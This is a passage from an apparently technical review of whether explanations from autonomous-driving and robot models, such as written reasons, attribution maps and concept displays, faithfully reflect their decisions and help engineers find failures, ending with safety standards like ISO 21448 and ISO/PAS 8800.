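| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

AutoVLA also followed its stated direction in 66 of 74 scenes on PhysicalAI-AV. ORION stated a direction too rarely for a conclusion.

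The Alpamayo results look like coin tosses, but the endpoint is a poor measure of a small nudge. The Alpamayo models plan 6.4 seconds ahead. At 10 metres per second, the car travels s = 64 metres in that time, and on a bend of radius r the road itself moves sideways by about

s² / 2r

With r = 300 metres, that is 6.8 metres. If a car moved one metre to the left within a lane that bends right, it would end nearly 6 metres to the right of its initial heading, and the endpoint test would count this as a contradiction.

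Yu and colleagues describe a real case of this. Alpamayo 1.5 stated that it would nudge left because of a trash bin in its lane. The car did move left within the lane, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it, but the path ended 6.58 metres to the right because the lane curved that way.

If nudges are small and roads bend left and right about equally often, even a model that always did what it stated would score close to 50%. The agreement rates therefore can't separate such a model from one whose text is unrelated to its path. The tiny median gaps are stronger evidence of a mismatch, because bends in opposite directions should largely cancel out, so the nudges should show up in the medians. Still, a median over so few scenes is imprecise when the roads vary by several metres. And if a car steers around a parked truck and returns to its lane, its endpoint doesn't show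 the nudge.

A better check compares the path with the lane. Yu and colleagues collected 150 pairs of reasons and paths from Alpamayo 1.5 in simulated reconstructions of real drives. They first judged the reasons without looking at the paths, and rejected 50, 43 of them for claims the images did not support. They accepted 16 of 42 reasons for lane changes and 40 of 52 for following another vehicle. In 74 of the remaining 100 pairs, the path carried out the stated manoeuvre. This suggests that the endpoint test makes the model look worse than it is, but the figure is not a direct correction of the 46%, because it covers stopping and following as well as steering and excludes the rejected reasons. One person labelled most of the pairs. The sample also favoured unusual scenes, so the rates don't describe ordinary driving.

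AutoVLA's 93% may instead overstate how much its text influences its path, because its inputs include a driving instruction that both may follow. A gap of 7 metres also suggests that many of these scenes were turns at junctions, where the direction is easy to get right. This would explain why AutoVLA's path matches its stated direction so often but hardly changes when someone edits the decision in its text. An engineer who compared only text and path would trust AutoVLA most, but the edits suggest that the content of Alpamayo-1.5's text has more influence.

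### Removing the object that the reason cites

The KAIST team also tested whether the reasons depend on the scene. When a model's text cited a single physical object, the team erased that object from every camera view and had the model write new reasons and plan a new path. The editing tool also removed shadows and reflections, which could otherwise have revealed the object. The final set contained 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

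The new reasons consistently left out the removed object, which shows that the models do not simply recite stock phrases regardless of the images. But the new path did not always match the new reasons. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 described a nudge to the right around a stopped truck. With the truck removed, it described a nudge to the left because of another vehicle, yet the two paths were almost the same. The team doesn't report how often this happened, and it judged by inspection whether the paths matched the reasons.

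Even if the path and the reasons changed together, that would not show that the reasons caused the path to change. The truck could affect the reasons and the path through separate computations in the model.

The test also starts from an object that the model mentioned, but a missed pedestrian never appears in the text. If a driving VLA had the invented detector's weakness and a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, it might write "keep speed because the road is clear" and drive on. The text would match the path and correctly indicate that the model had not registered the pedestrian, but it would not mention crosswalk paint. An engineer could insert "a pedestrian is crossing ahead" into the text. If the car then braked, the path could follow the text, and the fault would probably lie in what the model extracted from the images. If the car drove on, the written reasons would be a poor guide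 to its decisions. Either way, she would have to add crosswalk paint to the image to find the cause.

### Useful reasons and faithful reasons

Writing reasons can improve a model's driving even if the reasons do not reflect the process that produced its actions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning functional if it improves performance and faithful if it reflects that process.

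In *Lost in Fog* (2026), Nvidia researchers Priyadershi and Frtunikj provide functional evidence by running Alpamayo R1 with and without its written reasons. Its path averaged 2.06 metres from the human driver's with reasons and 2.33 metres without. They suppressed the reasons by limiting the output to a single token, so the improvement may have come from the extra computation used to write the reasons rather than from their content.

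Foutter and colleagues describe a faithful model as a chain:

o → z₁ → z₂ → z₃ → a

Here o is what the model observes, z₁ is its description of the scene, z₂ is its justification, z₃ is a decision such as "turn right", and a is the path. In a mechanistically faithful model, each step depends only on the one before it. If someone overwrites the decision "keep lane" with "turn right", the path must turn right, because the images can affect the path only through the decision.

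Testing this requires interventions, which are impractical to run throughout training. Foutter and colleagues therefore use a weaker condition, consistency:

𝓕 = Π R(u, v)

R(u, v) is 1 if v fits u and 0 otherwise. The product covers the four links in the chain and the pair (z₂, a), to check that the path carries out the justification. Any mismatch makes 𝓕 zero.

They prove that consistency is necessary for mechanistic faithfulness. If each step comes only from the step before it, its content must be traceable to that step, so a perfect judge would find each pair of adjacent steps consistent. Consistency is not sufficient, because the model's action may not depend on the text. For example, a model could brake directly in response to the image while another part of it generates an accurate sentence about the pedestrian and the braking. The judge would find every pair consistent, even though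 changing the sentence would not affect the braking.

The proof of necessity relies on a loose definition of "fits". Suppose a model mistakes a patch of fog for a truck, writes "stop for the truck", and stops because of that text. The reason is false but faithful, and an investigator would need to know it. A judge who compares the description with the scene would still mark it as inconsistent. A failed check can therefore indicate either a perception error or an unfaithful reason, and an engineer has to find out which. The chain is also unrealistically strict, since a decision such as "turn right" can't determine a path in metres unless the model also uses the images.

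### Training a model to be consistent

Foutter and colleagues first tested whether a model that drives better also gives better reasons. They compared two versions of Alpamayo on 200 samples, one trained only on examples and the other trained further with reinforcement learning. An annotator looked at the input image and both responses, then judged whether the responses differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene.

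The further training improved sideways accuracy most reliably when the annotator also preferred the new reasons. But it often improved the path when both sets of reasons were equally ungrounded, and even when the older ones were better. Foutter and colleagues call the coupling between reasons and path "inconclusive", which is fair. The comparison shows that training can improve the path without improving the reasons, but it did not test whether the reasons affected the path.

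Foutter and colleagues then built a critic called Pinocchio, a vision-language model that estimates whether each pair in the chain is consistent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled its training data. On 100 traces, Gemini's labels matched the majority of four human annotators in 87–95% of cases, depending on the pair. Pinocchio's balanced accuracy against held-out labels was 0.87. They then trained a driving model on about 100,000 scenes from the United States, using Pinocchio's scores and path accuracy as the reward. The table shows results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

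| Reward used in further training | Average path error | Fully consistent outputs |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Path accuracy | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Match with expert reasons | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Path accuracy and Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

Pinocchio raised consistency by 18 percentage points over training for path accuracy, but its path error was slightly larger. It was only 4 points more consistent than training with a reward for matching expert reasons. That reward led to more accurate scene descriptions (76.9% against 69.2%), while Pinocchio's advantage came from paths that matched the reasons.

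These gains are in consistency, so they don't establish that the path depends on the text. The evaluation is also partly circular, because Gemini labelled the data that trained the critic, the critic rewarded the driving model, and Gemini then scored the result. A model trained this way could learn to fit peculiarities in Gemini's scoring.

Foutter and colleagues also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to images of 66 scenes. Their model responded to the hazard in both text and path, with the two correctly linked, in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. With 66 scenes, that is about five successes against three, so the 1.6-fold improvement they report is less reliable than the finding that every model failed in more than 90% of cases.

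### Where the 0.99 correlation comes from

In their comparison of explanation methods with safety standards, Priyadershi and colleagues report a much more favourable figure, a correlation of 0.99 between the consistency of written reasons and "trajectory safety". This seems at first to conflict with the KAIST results.

The number comes from Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who degraded the images in 1,996 driving clips in eight ways, using four levels of noise, two changes in brightness and two densities of fog. For each clip, they compared the reasons and path that Alpamayo R1 produced from the degraded images with those it produced from the clean ones. They counted reasons as "consistent" if the wording stayed exactly the same, whether or not the reasons matched the path. They measured "safety" as the distance between the path from the degraded images and the path from the clean ones, and did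 not measure collisions.

The correlation of 0.99 comes from eight points, each the average for one kind of degradation. At the weakest noise level, 18% of the reasons changed and 19% of the paths moved by more than the study's 5-metre limit. At the strongest, 53% of the reasons changed and 71% of the paths moved that far. Stronger noise disturbs both outputs, so the averages rise together. Across the 15,968 individual cases, the correlation was 0.53, so a change in the reasons accounts for about 28% of the variation in the path.

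The distances are also easy to misread because the study defines deviation as a norm over all 64 points of the path. The mean deviation was 21.8 metres when the reasons changed and 4.1 metres when they did not. Dividing by √64 gives a typical shift of about 2.7 and 0.5 metres per point, and the 5-metre limit corresponds to about 0.6 metres per point. The average error against the human driver's path rose from 2.00 metres to 2.30 under the strongest noise.

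The two sets of results are compatible. Priyadershi and Frtunikj changed the images, which can alter the text and the path separately, while the KAIST team isolated the influence of the text by changing it and keeping the images fixed. Priyadershi and Frtunikj call their result correlational and note that the text and the path may share earlier representations.

A correlation can still be useful as a warning. Under mild noise, a change in the reasons flagged 79% of the large deviations and raised a false alarm in 4% of the other cases. Under the strongest noise, it flagged 63%, with 27% false alarms. But this monitor can't yet be used on the road, because a vehicle there has no clean copy of its images for comparison.

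Yu and colleagues avoid that problem by comparing the reasons with the path from the same moment. Among their 100 pairs with acceptable reasons, 7 of the 9 unsafe paths contradicted the reasons, compared with 19 of the 91 safe ones. Their best automatic monitor used a detailed map to measure the path relative to the lane. It flagged the same seven unsafe paths and raised 18 false alarms. The other two unsafe paths matched their reasons, so comparing paths with reasons could not have caught them.

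### Answers without images

General-purpose vision-language models can give plausible answers about a road they cannot see. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) tested six open models on 520 road images and 26,788 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. When shown a blank image instead, the models often still gave confident recommendations. The paper cites DriveBench, a 2025 benchmark, for a similar finding with degraded and missing images.

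They also added artificial fog, rain or snow to clear scenes. The models changed only 29% of their answers on average, ranging from 13% for Moondream 2B to 39% for PaliGemma 3B. A low figure is a warning sign, but a higher one isn't necessarily better, because the measure counts any change, right or wrong, and some answers should stay the same in bad weather.

Rewording the weather questions without changing their meaning left 79–87% of answers unchanged. When the questions were negated, however, five of the six models were correct in only 37–52% of cases, about as good as guessing or worse. The sixth, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, was correct in 73%.

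These models answer questions and do not drive, so their results don't carry over directly to driving VLAs. Blanking the cameras moved the KAIST models' paths by more than 2 metres on average, which shows that those models use images to plan. The question-answering results matter more for engineers who want to ask a general model why a robot failed. It may give a sensible explanation based on what usually happens on roads rather than on the recording. A simple check is to ask the same question without the recording.

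### Models that diagnose another robot's failure

REFLECT (2023) summarises a robot's experiences from images and other sensor data to explain and correct its failures. Later systems rely mostly on vision-language models. *Which Hand Was Late?* (Bonin, Strickland and Durand, 2026) describes several of them. AHA takes a sequence of images and writes an explanation of the failure. RoboFAC works from video and also identifies and locates the error. ViFailback turns the diagnosis into visual corrections for the robot, and ARMOR refines its failure detection and explanation together. I-FailSense is a vision-language model trained further to detect robot failures.

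Most of this work concerns a single robot arm. According to Bonin and colleagues, researchers typically create the failures by disturbing a successful demonstration, so the cause is visible in the scene. They then score the explanation using a classifier, its similarity to a reference text, or a language model as judge. High scores show that a system can recognise the kinds of faults researchers inserted. They are weaker evidence that it can explain why a learned robot model failed on its own, because a recording of the robot's movements doesn't show what the model's network extracted from the images.

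### Which hand was late

Bonin and colleagues built a task in which the cause of each failure is known. In a simulator, one robot arm turns a key-shaped tool in a lock while the other pushes the door. The key springs back when released, so the door opens only if the push exceeds a hidden threshold while the key is turned. A script controlled both arms and inserted faults, and the simulator's record of forces and positions showed the cause of each failure. Of the 758 attempts, 174 succeeded, 198 failed because of a wrong gesture, 133 because of bad timing, 134 because of too little force, and 119 because of both bad timing and too little force.

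They gave Qwen3-VL 8B two camera frames from each attempt and asked, in three different wordings, whether a particular hand had acted too late. They also trained a linear probe to predict the answer from the model's activations. The table shows how well each wording and the probe separated late attempts from attempts with too little force, measured by AUROC among attempts on the same door.

| | Tool hand late | Pushing hand late |
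|---|---|---|
| Answer, median of three wordings | 0.497 | 0.604 |
| Answer, worst to best wording | 0.468–0.976 | 0.368–0.973 |
| Probe on the internal state | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| Answer after an example of success, median | 0.971 | 0.793 |

The model's answers about the same images ranged from nearly perfect to no better than guessing, depending on how the question was worded. An engineer who asked only once could therefore record a confident diagnosis that a different wording would have reversed. Showing the model a successful attempt on the same door beforehand improved its answers a great deal.

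The probe results do not justify Bonin and colleagues' conclusion that the model knows which hand was late but does not say so. The probe learned from labelled attempts on other doors, while the model answered without such training. The images also made it easy to tell which arm was late, because the arms followed a fixed schedule and a late arm was in the wrong place at a set time. When the arms started at random times, the scores of a probe on ordinary image features fell to 0.63 and 0.58. The probe on Qwen's internal state may also depend on the schedule, but nobody reported the same test on it.

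They also found that the direction the probe used in the activations was almost unrelated to the one that determined the answer. This held even when the example of success had made the answers accurate, so a model can answer correctly without using the probe's direction. The comparison shows that a trained probe could read the information from the activations, but the model's answers did not reliably reflect it.

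A probe on the recorded positions and velocities of both arms did at least as well on this task, scoring 1.000 and 0.970 with only 108 numbers per attempt. Sensor data from just one hand could be misleading. When the tool hand was late, the pushing hand's force sensor recorded a normal push against a door that stayed shut, which looked the same as a push that was too weak.

Some causes could not be recovered from any recording. When the tool hand was late, the data did not show whether the push would also have been too weak, because the threshold was hidden and the key had not been turned when the push came. The best possible AUROC was 0.500, which is no better than chance. Naming a single cause in such a case is a guess, even if the explanation is well written.

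Bonin and colleagues tested the consequences by replaying the 386 attempts that had failed because of timing, force or both. A policy that attributed each failure to a single cause and tried one correction at a time repaired 211 of them within two tries. Another policy checked only whether the hands had acted together, applied the matching correction, and tried both corrections if the first failed. It repaired 297, as many as a policy given the true cause.

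## Whether explanations help people find failures

An explanation can be faithful and still not help the person who reads it. The coefficients of a linear model describe it completely, yet Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found in 2018 that people who could see the coefficients of a house-price model still struggled to spot its mistakes. Only experiments with people can show whether explanations help, and these experiments measure three different outcomes:

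1. **Predicting what the model will do.** Participants guess the output for a new input, and the researchers compare the guess with the real output.
2. **Noticing that the model is defective.** Participants judge whether the model is fit for use, and the researchers know whether it is.
3. **Finding the cause.** Participants name what made the model fail, and the researchers check the answer against a fault that they planted or confirmed by intervention.

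A person can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. Suppose the invented detector's 95 pedestrians at crosswalks were all in towns, and the five it missed were on country roads. An engineer who believes the detector works in towns and fails in the country would predict all 100 results correctly. But she would be wrong about the cause, and her predictions would fail when somebody crossed a town street between crosswalks. A colleague who knows only that the detector missed five people has noticed the defect but can't explain it or predict the next miss. An engineer who correctly identifies the reliance on paint may still predict badly on worn crosswalks, because she does not know how much paint the detector needs.

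Alqaraawi and colleagues reported in 2020 that maps from layer-wise relevance propagation helped people understand an image classifier but did little to help them predict its output for new images.

### Four planted bugs

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) sorted bugs into three classes by where they arise. Data contamination is a defect in the training images or labels, model contamination is a defect in the weights, and test-time contamination is a mismatch between the training data and the images the model later receives. They planted four bugs from these classes and examined how the bugs affected attribution maps.

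The first was a spurious cue, which the researchers created by training a network to distinguish birds from dogs with every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network then classified pictures of empty skies and forests as "bird" and "dog" with 97% accuracy. The maps from all 15 methods closely resembled a reference map of the background, scoring 0.78 to 0.98 on the SSIM index. However, the researchers built that reference partly from each method's own map of the background without the animal, so each method was partly compared with itself. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against a plain mask of the background, and the other two scored below 0.08.

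For the second bug, they mislabelled 10% of the training images. The map for a mislabelled image looked much like the map from a network trained with the correct label (similarity 0.73 to 0.99), so an engineer could not use the maps to find the bad labels. Influence functions, which estimate how much each training image affects the loss on a given image, were more promising in a preliminary test, where finding mislabelled examples required checking an average of 11% of the training set.

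The third bug was a network with randomised upper layers. Guided backpropagation and several related methods failed to reveal it, as they had in the earlier sanity checks.

For the fourth, the researchers ran pictures of clothing through networks trained on other things, such as handwritten digits. The Integrated Gradients maps looked fairly similar to those from a network trained on clothing (0.67 to 0.70), although their pixel rankings were unrelated. A person comparing the maps could easily have missed the difference, though a program could have detected it.

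### Judging the model by its predictions

The same study asked 54 people, recruited through a university mailing list, to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% reported some experience with machine learning. Participants saw pictures of dogs with the predicted breeds and attribution maps. They rated whether the model was ready to be sold, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

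Participants firmly rejected three of the defective models. One had learned from random labels, another had a randomised last layer, and the third had to classify breeds it had never seen. In each case, participants relied mainly on the wrong predictions and rarely on the maps. The type of map did matter for the fourth defective model, which relied on backgrounds. The table gives the average ratings.

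| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal model | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Model that relied on backgrounds | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients from several noisy copies of an image. Participants using Integrated Gradients rated the defective model slightly higher than the normal one.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants failed to identify defective models using attributions, but this is too harsh on two of the methods, gradients and SmoothGrad. With these, ratings of the background model fell by more than 1.5 points, and most participants explained that the map had not highlighted the part of the image they expected. The test pictures had the same backgrounds as the training pictures, so the predictions were probably correct and gave little reason for suspicion. Still, some participants recommended the model, and overall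 they rejected it less firmly than they rejected the others.

The study had no group that saw predictions without maps, so it cannot show how much the maps contributed. People can tell without a heatmap that a model is wrong when it calls a beagle a pug, and the researchers acknowledge that people might rely more on maps in an unfamiliar task. An engineer investigating a missed pedestrian already knows that the output was wrong. She needs to find the cause, and the ratings did not measure whether people could identify it.

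### A cue that the engineer does not suspect

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) begin *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* with an engineer who receives a network for diagnosing knee arthritis from X-rays. She doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital tag in the images, and they ask whether explanations could alert her.

To find out, they trained networks to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, grade arthritis from X-rays of knees, and recognise ten breeds of dog. In the training images for one class, they planted a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. They then measured how strongly each network relied on the cue:

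spurious score = P(network chooses class j once the cue is added | it did not choose j before)

Class j is the class that had the cue in training. A network with a score above 0.85 counted as defective, and one with scores below 0.1 for every cue and class counted as normal. The equivalent score for the invented detector is the share of previously missed pedestrians that it detects after someone adds crosswalk paint, which is 1.

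Three measures compare the explanations:

- **Known cue.** How closely does the defective network's explanation of an image with the cue match an ideal one that marks only the cue?
- **Cause for concern.** How similar are the explanations from the defective and normal networks for images without the cue? If they are very similar, nothing will alert an engineer who has only such images.
- **False alarm.** How similar are the two networks' explanations for images with the cue? A variant compares the normal network's explanation with the ideal one. High similarity means that the method may suggest reliance on a cue the network ignores.

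For attribution maps, the study again used SSIM, treating 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and above 0.75 as high. The table shows how closely the maps matched the tag.

| Task and network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, relied on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hand X-rays, normal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
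| Dogs, relied on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, normal | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag whether or not the network relied on it. For dogs the two cases were almost indistinguishable, and gradient maps matched the tag better in the normal network than in the one that relied on it. An engineer who saw the tag marked would have little reason to conclude that the network used it. Some of this similarity may be an artefact of SSIM, because a map of a small tag is mostly blank and SSIM gives two pictures a higher score when they are blank in the same places.

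The methods did much worse with the blurred background. Even when the researchers knew where to look, the maps' similarity to the ideal was only 0.13 to 0.35. A blurred background gives readers no distinct object to recognise in the heatmap, and the same would be true of fog or a slightly defocused camera.

The evidence on unknown cues is harder to interpret. On images without the tag, the two networks' gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients maps differed, with similarities of only 0.32 to 0.42. But an engineer has no normal copy of the network for comparison, and two normal networks might differ as much. Attribution maps also cannot succeed on this measure, because a map cannot highlight a tag that is not in the picture.

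TCAV, which tests whether a class score is sensitive to a concept the engineer has chosen, raised fewer false alarms. It revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the defective and normal networks gave similar results. ACE doesn't require the engineer to choose concepts, because it proposes its own by cutting images into segments. In the researchers' trial, the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

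The spurious score offers a simpler way to test for known cues. An engineer who already suspects the tag can paste it onto ordinary X-rays and count how many predictions change, as the researchers did, without using an explanation method. Explanations would be most valuable for suggesting cues that engineers don't yet suspect, but the evidence that they help is weakest for that use.

### What 200 people did with the explanations

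The 2022 study also included an experiment with 200 participants, who were randomly assigned to two groups. Only one group was told about possible spurious cues. Participants saw dog-breed classifiers with SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, the most influential training images or no explanation, then rated on the same five-point scale whether they would recommend the model. The table gives the median ratings.

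| Group and model | SmoothGrad | TCAV | Influential images | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not told, normal | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Not told, defective | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Told, normal | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Told, defective | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Participants who had not been told of the cues did not clearly reject the defective models, whichever explanation they saw. Of those who had been told, only the TCAV users rejected the models, with a median rating of 2. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective when people use them without knowing the cue.

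The explanations did have some effect, though. Participants who did not know about the cues rated the defective models at 3 with any of the explanations and 4 without one, and the study reports these differences as statistically significant. A rating of 3 expresses doubt rather than rejection, but that can be enough to make a team run more tests. Participants shown SmoothGrad or TCAV also rated the normal models a point higher than the defective ones. Those shown influential images rated both the same, so they may have been more cautious about every model.

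TCAV's apparent success among the informed participants is also uncertain. The warning lowered the median rating for defective models from 3 to 2, but it also lowered the median for normal models from 4 to 3, so the gap stayed at one point. The warning may have made TCAV users more suspicious in general without helping them tell defective models from normal ones. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

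Informed participants who saw no explanation rated the defective models higher than the normal ones. They could judge the models only by their predictions, and a model that exploits a cue can predict very well while the cue is present.

### Cues that explanations have exposed

Explanations have nevertheless exposed spurious cues in practice. In the best-known example, from 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that a classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. But they had deliberately trained it on snowy pictures of wolves, so the example shows that an explanation can reveal a cue its makers already knew about. The source tag on the horse photographs and the visible teeth in the head-pose failures are better evidence that explanations can help people discover unknown cues. Nobody had listed visible teeth as a possible cause of those failures. Adebayo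 and colleagues also cite work by DeGrave and colleagues on networks that relied on shortcuts to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays.

These successes are compatible with the 2022 results. The horse tag was visible, confined to one place and present in many of the pictures the researchers examined. An engineer who looks through maps of ordinary training images has a reasonable chance of noticing such a cue, even if maps of images without it would never show it. She would be much less likely to notice a blur.

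Success stories also don't show how often explanations help people find failures. Researchers publish the map that exposed a tag, but seldom the hundreds that revealed nothing useful or the cues that everyone overlooked. The planted-cue experiments are less realistic, but researchers can count the misses because they know which cues they planted.

### A concept display for safety drivers

The most favourable evidence from driving concerns prediction. Researchers at MIT and the self-driving company Motional developed the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which explains a vehicle's planner through concepts such as "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle". The work appeared first as a preprint (Kenny, Tomov and Shah, 2024) and then in *Nature* in 2026.

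MIT's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes how it works. The researchers insert a concept classifier into the middle of a trained planner:

sensor data → internal state → concepts → path

The last part of the planner must use the concepts to choose the path, and the driver sees the same concepts on a display. The researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled driving scenes and also trained it to imitate the original planner's decisions. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) reports a difference in driving performance of less than 1%.

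This design makes CW-Net's explanations more likely to be faithful than a heatmap or a sentence written alongside the path, because the displayed concepts help determine what the planner does. But this applies only to the planner with CW-Net inside it. The original planner could reach nearly the same decisions for other reasons, even if both versions drive similarly well. The concept labels could also be wrong. For example, the classifier might activate "close to cyclist" for pedestrians too, and the mislabeled concept would still affect the path.

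Kenny and colleagues deployed the system on a real self-driving car and concluded that its explanations improved the human driver's mental model of the car. MIT reports that the explanations helped safety drivers on a private track predict the vehicle's behaviour, and significantly improved predictions in online studies with scenes recorded in Las Vegas. But a statistically significant improvement can be small, and a few situations on a track are better treated as case studies than as an estimate of how often the display would help.

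In one case, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. The operator blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. According to Tomov, the display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that did not exist. The display thus helped them discover an explanation that nobody had proposed. Tomov attributes the error to the planner's training data, but the display alone could not establish that, because it shows only which concept was active. Engineers would still have to find out what in the scene activated the concept and how training had produced the link.

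In another case, the car stopped every time it approached a cyclist, so the safety driver assumed that the planner was responding to him. The display indicated that it was not, and the driver became more cautious. Later analysis confirmed that a backup braking system had stopped the car. The display had given the driver a better idea of what might happen if the backup failed, even though the car's visible behaviour had been correct every time.

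The two accounts of this case differ about what went wrong. MIT reports that the model was not properly configured to detect the cyclist, while Tomov writes that the vehicle detected him properly but the experimental planner did not base its decisions on him. Both can be true if another part of the vehicle detected the cyclist and the planner never received or used that information. The driver would get the same advice either way, to slow down near cyclists, but an engineer needs to know what failed to decide whether to repair the detector, the connection between the modules or the planner. The display explained only the planner, so it could not show that the backup system had applied the brakes.

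A display could help people predict a car's behaviour better and still show the wrong cause, just as "town" and "country" would predict the invented detector's results without causing them. Such a display may be enough for a safety driver who has to decide when to take over, but it could send an engineer to the wrong part of the system.

Motional built the vehicle and employs several of the researchers, so independent trials would be valuable. Tomov notes that the researchers used an earlier, experimental planner with notable gaps. A mature system might have fewer gaps for explanations to reveal.

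### Who took part

These studies provide little evidence about the people who would diagnose a perception failure. Neither debugging study selected participants for experience in safety engineering. About half of the 200 participants in the 2022 study had trained a machine-learning model, but only 30 described themselves as machine-learning researchers and 21 as practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. The X-ray experiments compared explanations by computer and involved no human participants; the people in the study judged only dog breeds.

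Professional engineers could do better than these participants because they know their sensors, can collect more data and have days rather than minutes to investigate. But they also have expectations about how their detector works, and may be more likely to accept a map that confirms them. The CW-Net trials included an experienced safety operator, but his task was to anticipate what the car would do, not diagnose its software.

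In *Seeing through the Eyes of AI* (2026), people with AI experience used an augmented-reality app to look for weaknesses in object detectors, one of which sometimes failed to detect salt or beans. They could watch the detector's output live, inspect its results offline and capture new data. This is closer to an engineer's real debugging than rating a fixed set of pictures, because participants could test a suspicion immediately. But the study was exploratory and mainly collected opinions on whether the app was useful. People can consider a tool useful even if it doesn't help them find more faults, so a follow-up would need to count the weaknesses they find with and without the explanations.

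### False confidence and how to limit it

A plausible explanation can make a defective model seem trustworthy, and this is a particular risk when the explanation shows the training images that most influenced a prediction. One common check is whether those images belong to the correct class. If a network relies on a hospital tag, the most influential images for a tagged X-ray will tend to be other tagged X-rays, which all belong to the same class because the researchers planted the tag in only one class. The defective network therefore does better on this check, a result that Adebayo and colleagues describe as "illusory confidence".

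Attribution maps can reassure people in a similar way. In the 2020 study, 30% of participants with gradient maps and 40% with SmoothGrad maps said they rated the normal model as they did because the map highlighted what they expected. They were right about that model, but a defective model's map can look just as reassuring.

Explanations do not always make people overconfident. In the 2022 study, they lowered ratings of defective models, and the cyclist display corrected a driver's excessive trust in the planner. The effect seems to depend on whether the explanation contradicts what the person already believes. People usually stop investigating when a map highlights the dog, but they may question the model if it highlights the bamboo instead.

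Neither debugging study tested whether training people to use explanations reduces this problem. The closest evidence is the effect of warning participants about spurious cues, which was mixed. The warning led TCAV users to reject defective models, but it also lowered their ratings of normal ones. Among SmoothGrad users, it did not lower the median rating of defective models. Telling people to be careful may therefore just make them more negative.

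A set procedure could give engineers clearer steps to follow. When they want to confirm that a model relies on a visible cue, Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing images that contain the cue and computing the explanation for the class it favours. Their false-alarm results suggest also computing the same explanation for a model known to ignore the cue. Before looking at any map, the engineers could also write down what they expect it to highlight if the model is sound and if it is defective. If the predictions are the same, the map cannot help them decide whether the model is defective, and they should change the input instead.

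This procedure is untested. Researchers evaluating it would have to include detectors that work properly as well as defective ones. Otherwise, engineers who learned to distrust every detector would get a perfect score.

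## Explanations in safety cases and accident investigations

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The overall claim might be that a delivery robot can cross the streets of one town by day without unreasonable risk to pedestrians. Engineers break that claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough to support with a test, an analysis or an operating record. For the invented detector, one such claim might be that it finds people wherever they cross. Its 95% success rate is weak evidence for this, because 95 of the 100 test pedestrians stood at crosswalks.

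An explanation can more easily refute a safety claim than support it. Suppose the claim is that a detector finds pedestrians without relying on crosswalk paint. If adding paint turns a miss into a detection, the claim is false. But a hundred heatmaps centred on pedestrians would not establish it, since the detector could still depend on the paint. The engineers have to retrain the detector and test it on people away from crosswalks. If it detects all of 300 independently chosen people, they can claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of people in such places, because a detector that missed 1% would find all 300 with a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. This calculation doesn't use the explanation, but without it the engineers might not have known to test people away from crosswalks.

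Explanations can also help elsewhere in the safety argument. When engineers list hazards, failure clusters can suggest triggering conditions nobody had thought of, as they did with the visible teeth in the head-pose failures. Once engineers have confirmed that a detector depends on paint, they know what to add to the training data. During verification, an intervention can show whether the detector passed a test only because a spurious cue was present. For monitoring on the road, the detector's own confidence has so far been a better warning signal than heatmaps. After an accident, an explanation may help investigators find the cause, and engineers must then revise whatever claim the accident disproved.

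### Requirements and advice

Priyadershi and colleagues point out that safety standards specify what an analysis has to achieve and leave the choice of method to the manufacturer. They read four publications clause by clause, looking for anything that calls for explanatory evidence.

ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to look for functional insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them, and to keep looking once the vehicles are in use. An explanation method can help, but a team could also do this work with test drives and expert review.

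ISO/PAS 8800 goes further by requiring, in its binding clauses, a safety analysis that identifies the AI errors, faults and functional insufficiencies in the chain leading to a hazard. The manufacturer must also identify insufficiencies in the dataset. An annex treats explainability as a safety-related property, and other clauses list causal Bayesian networks and counterfactual analysis as techniques that manufacturers can use but are not required to.

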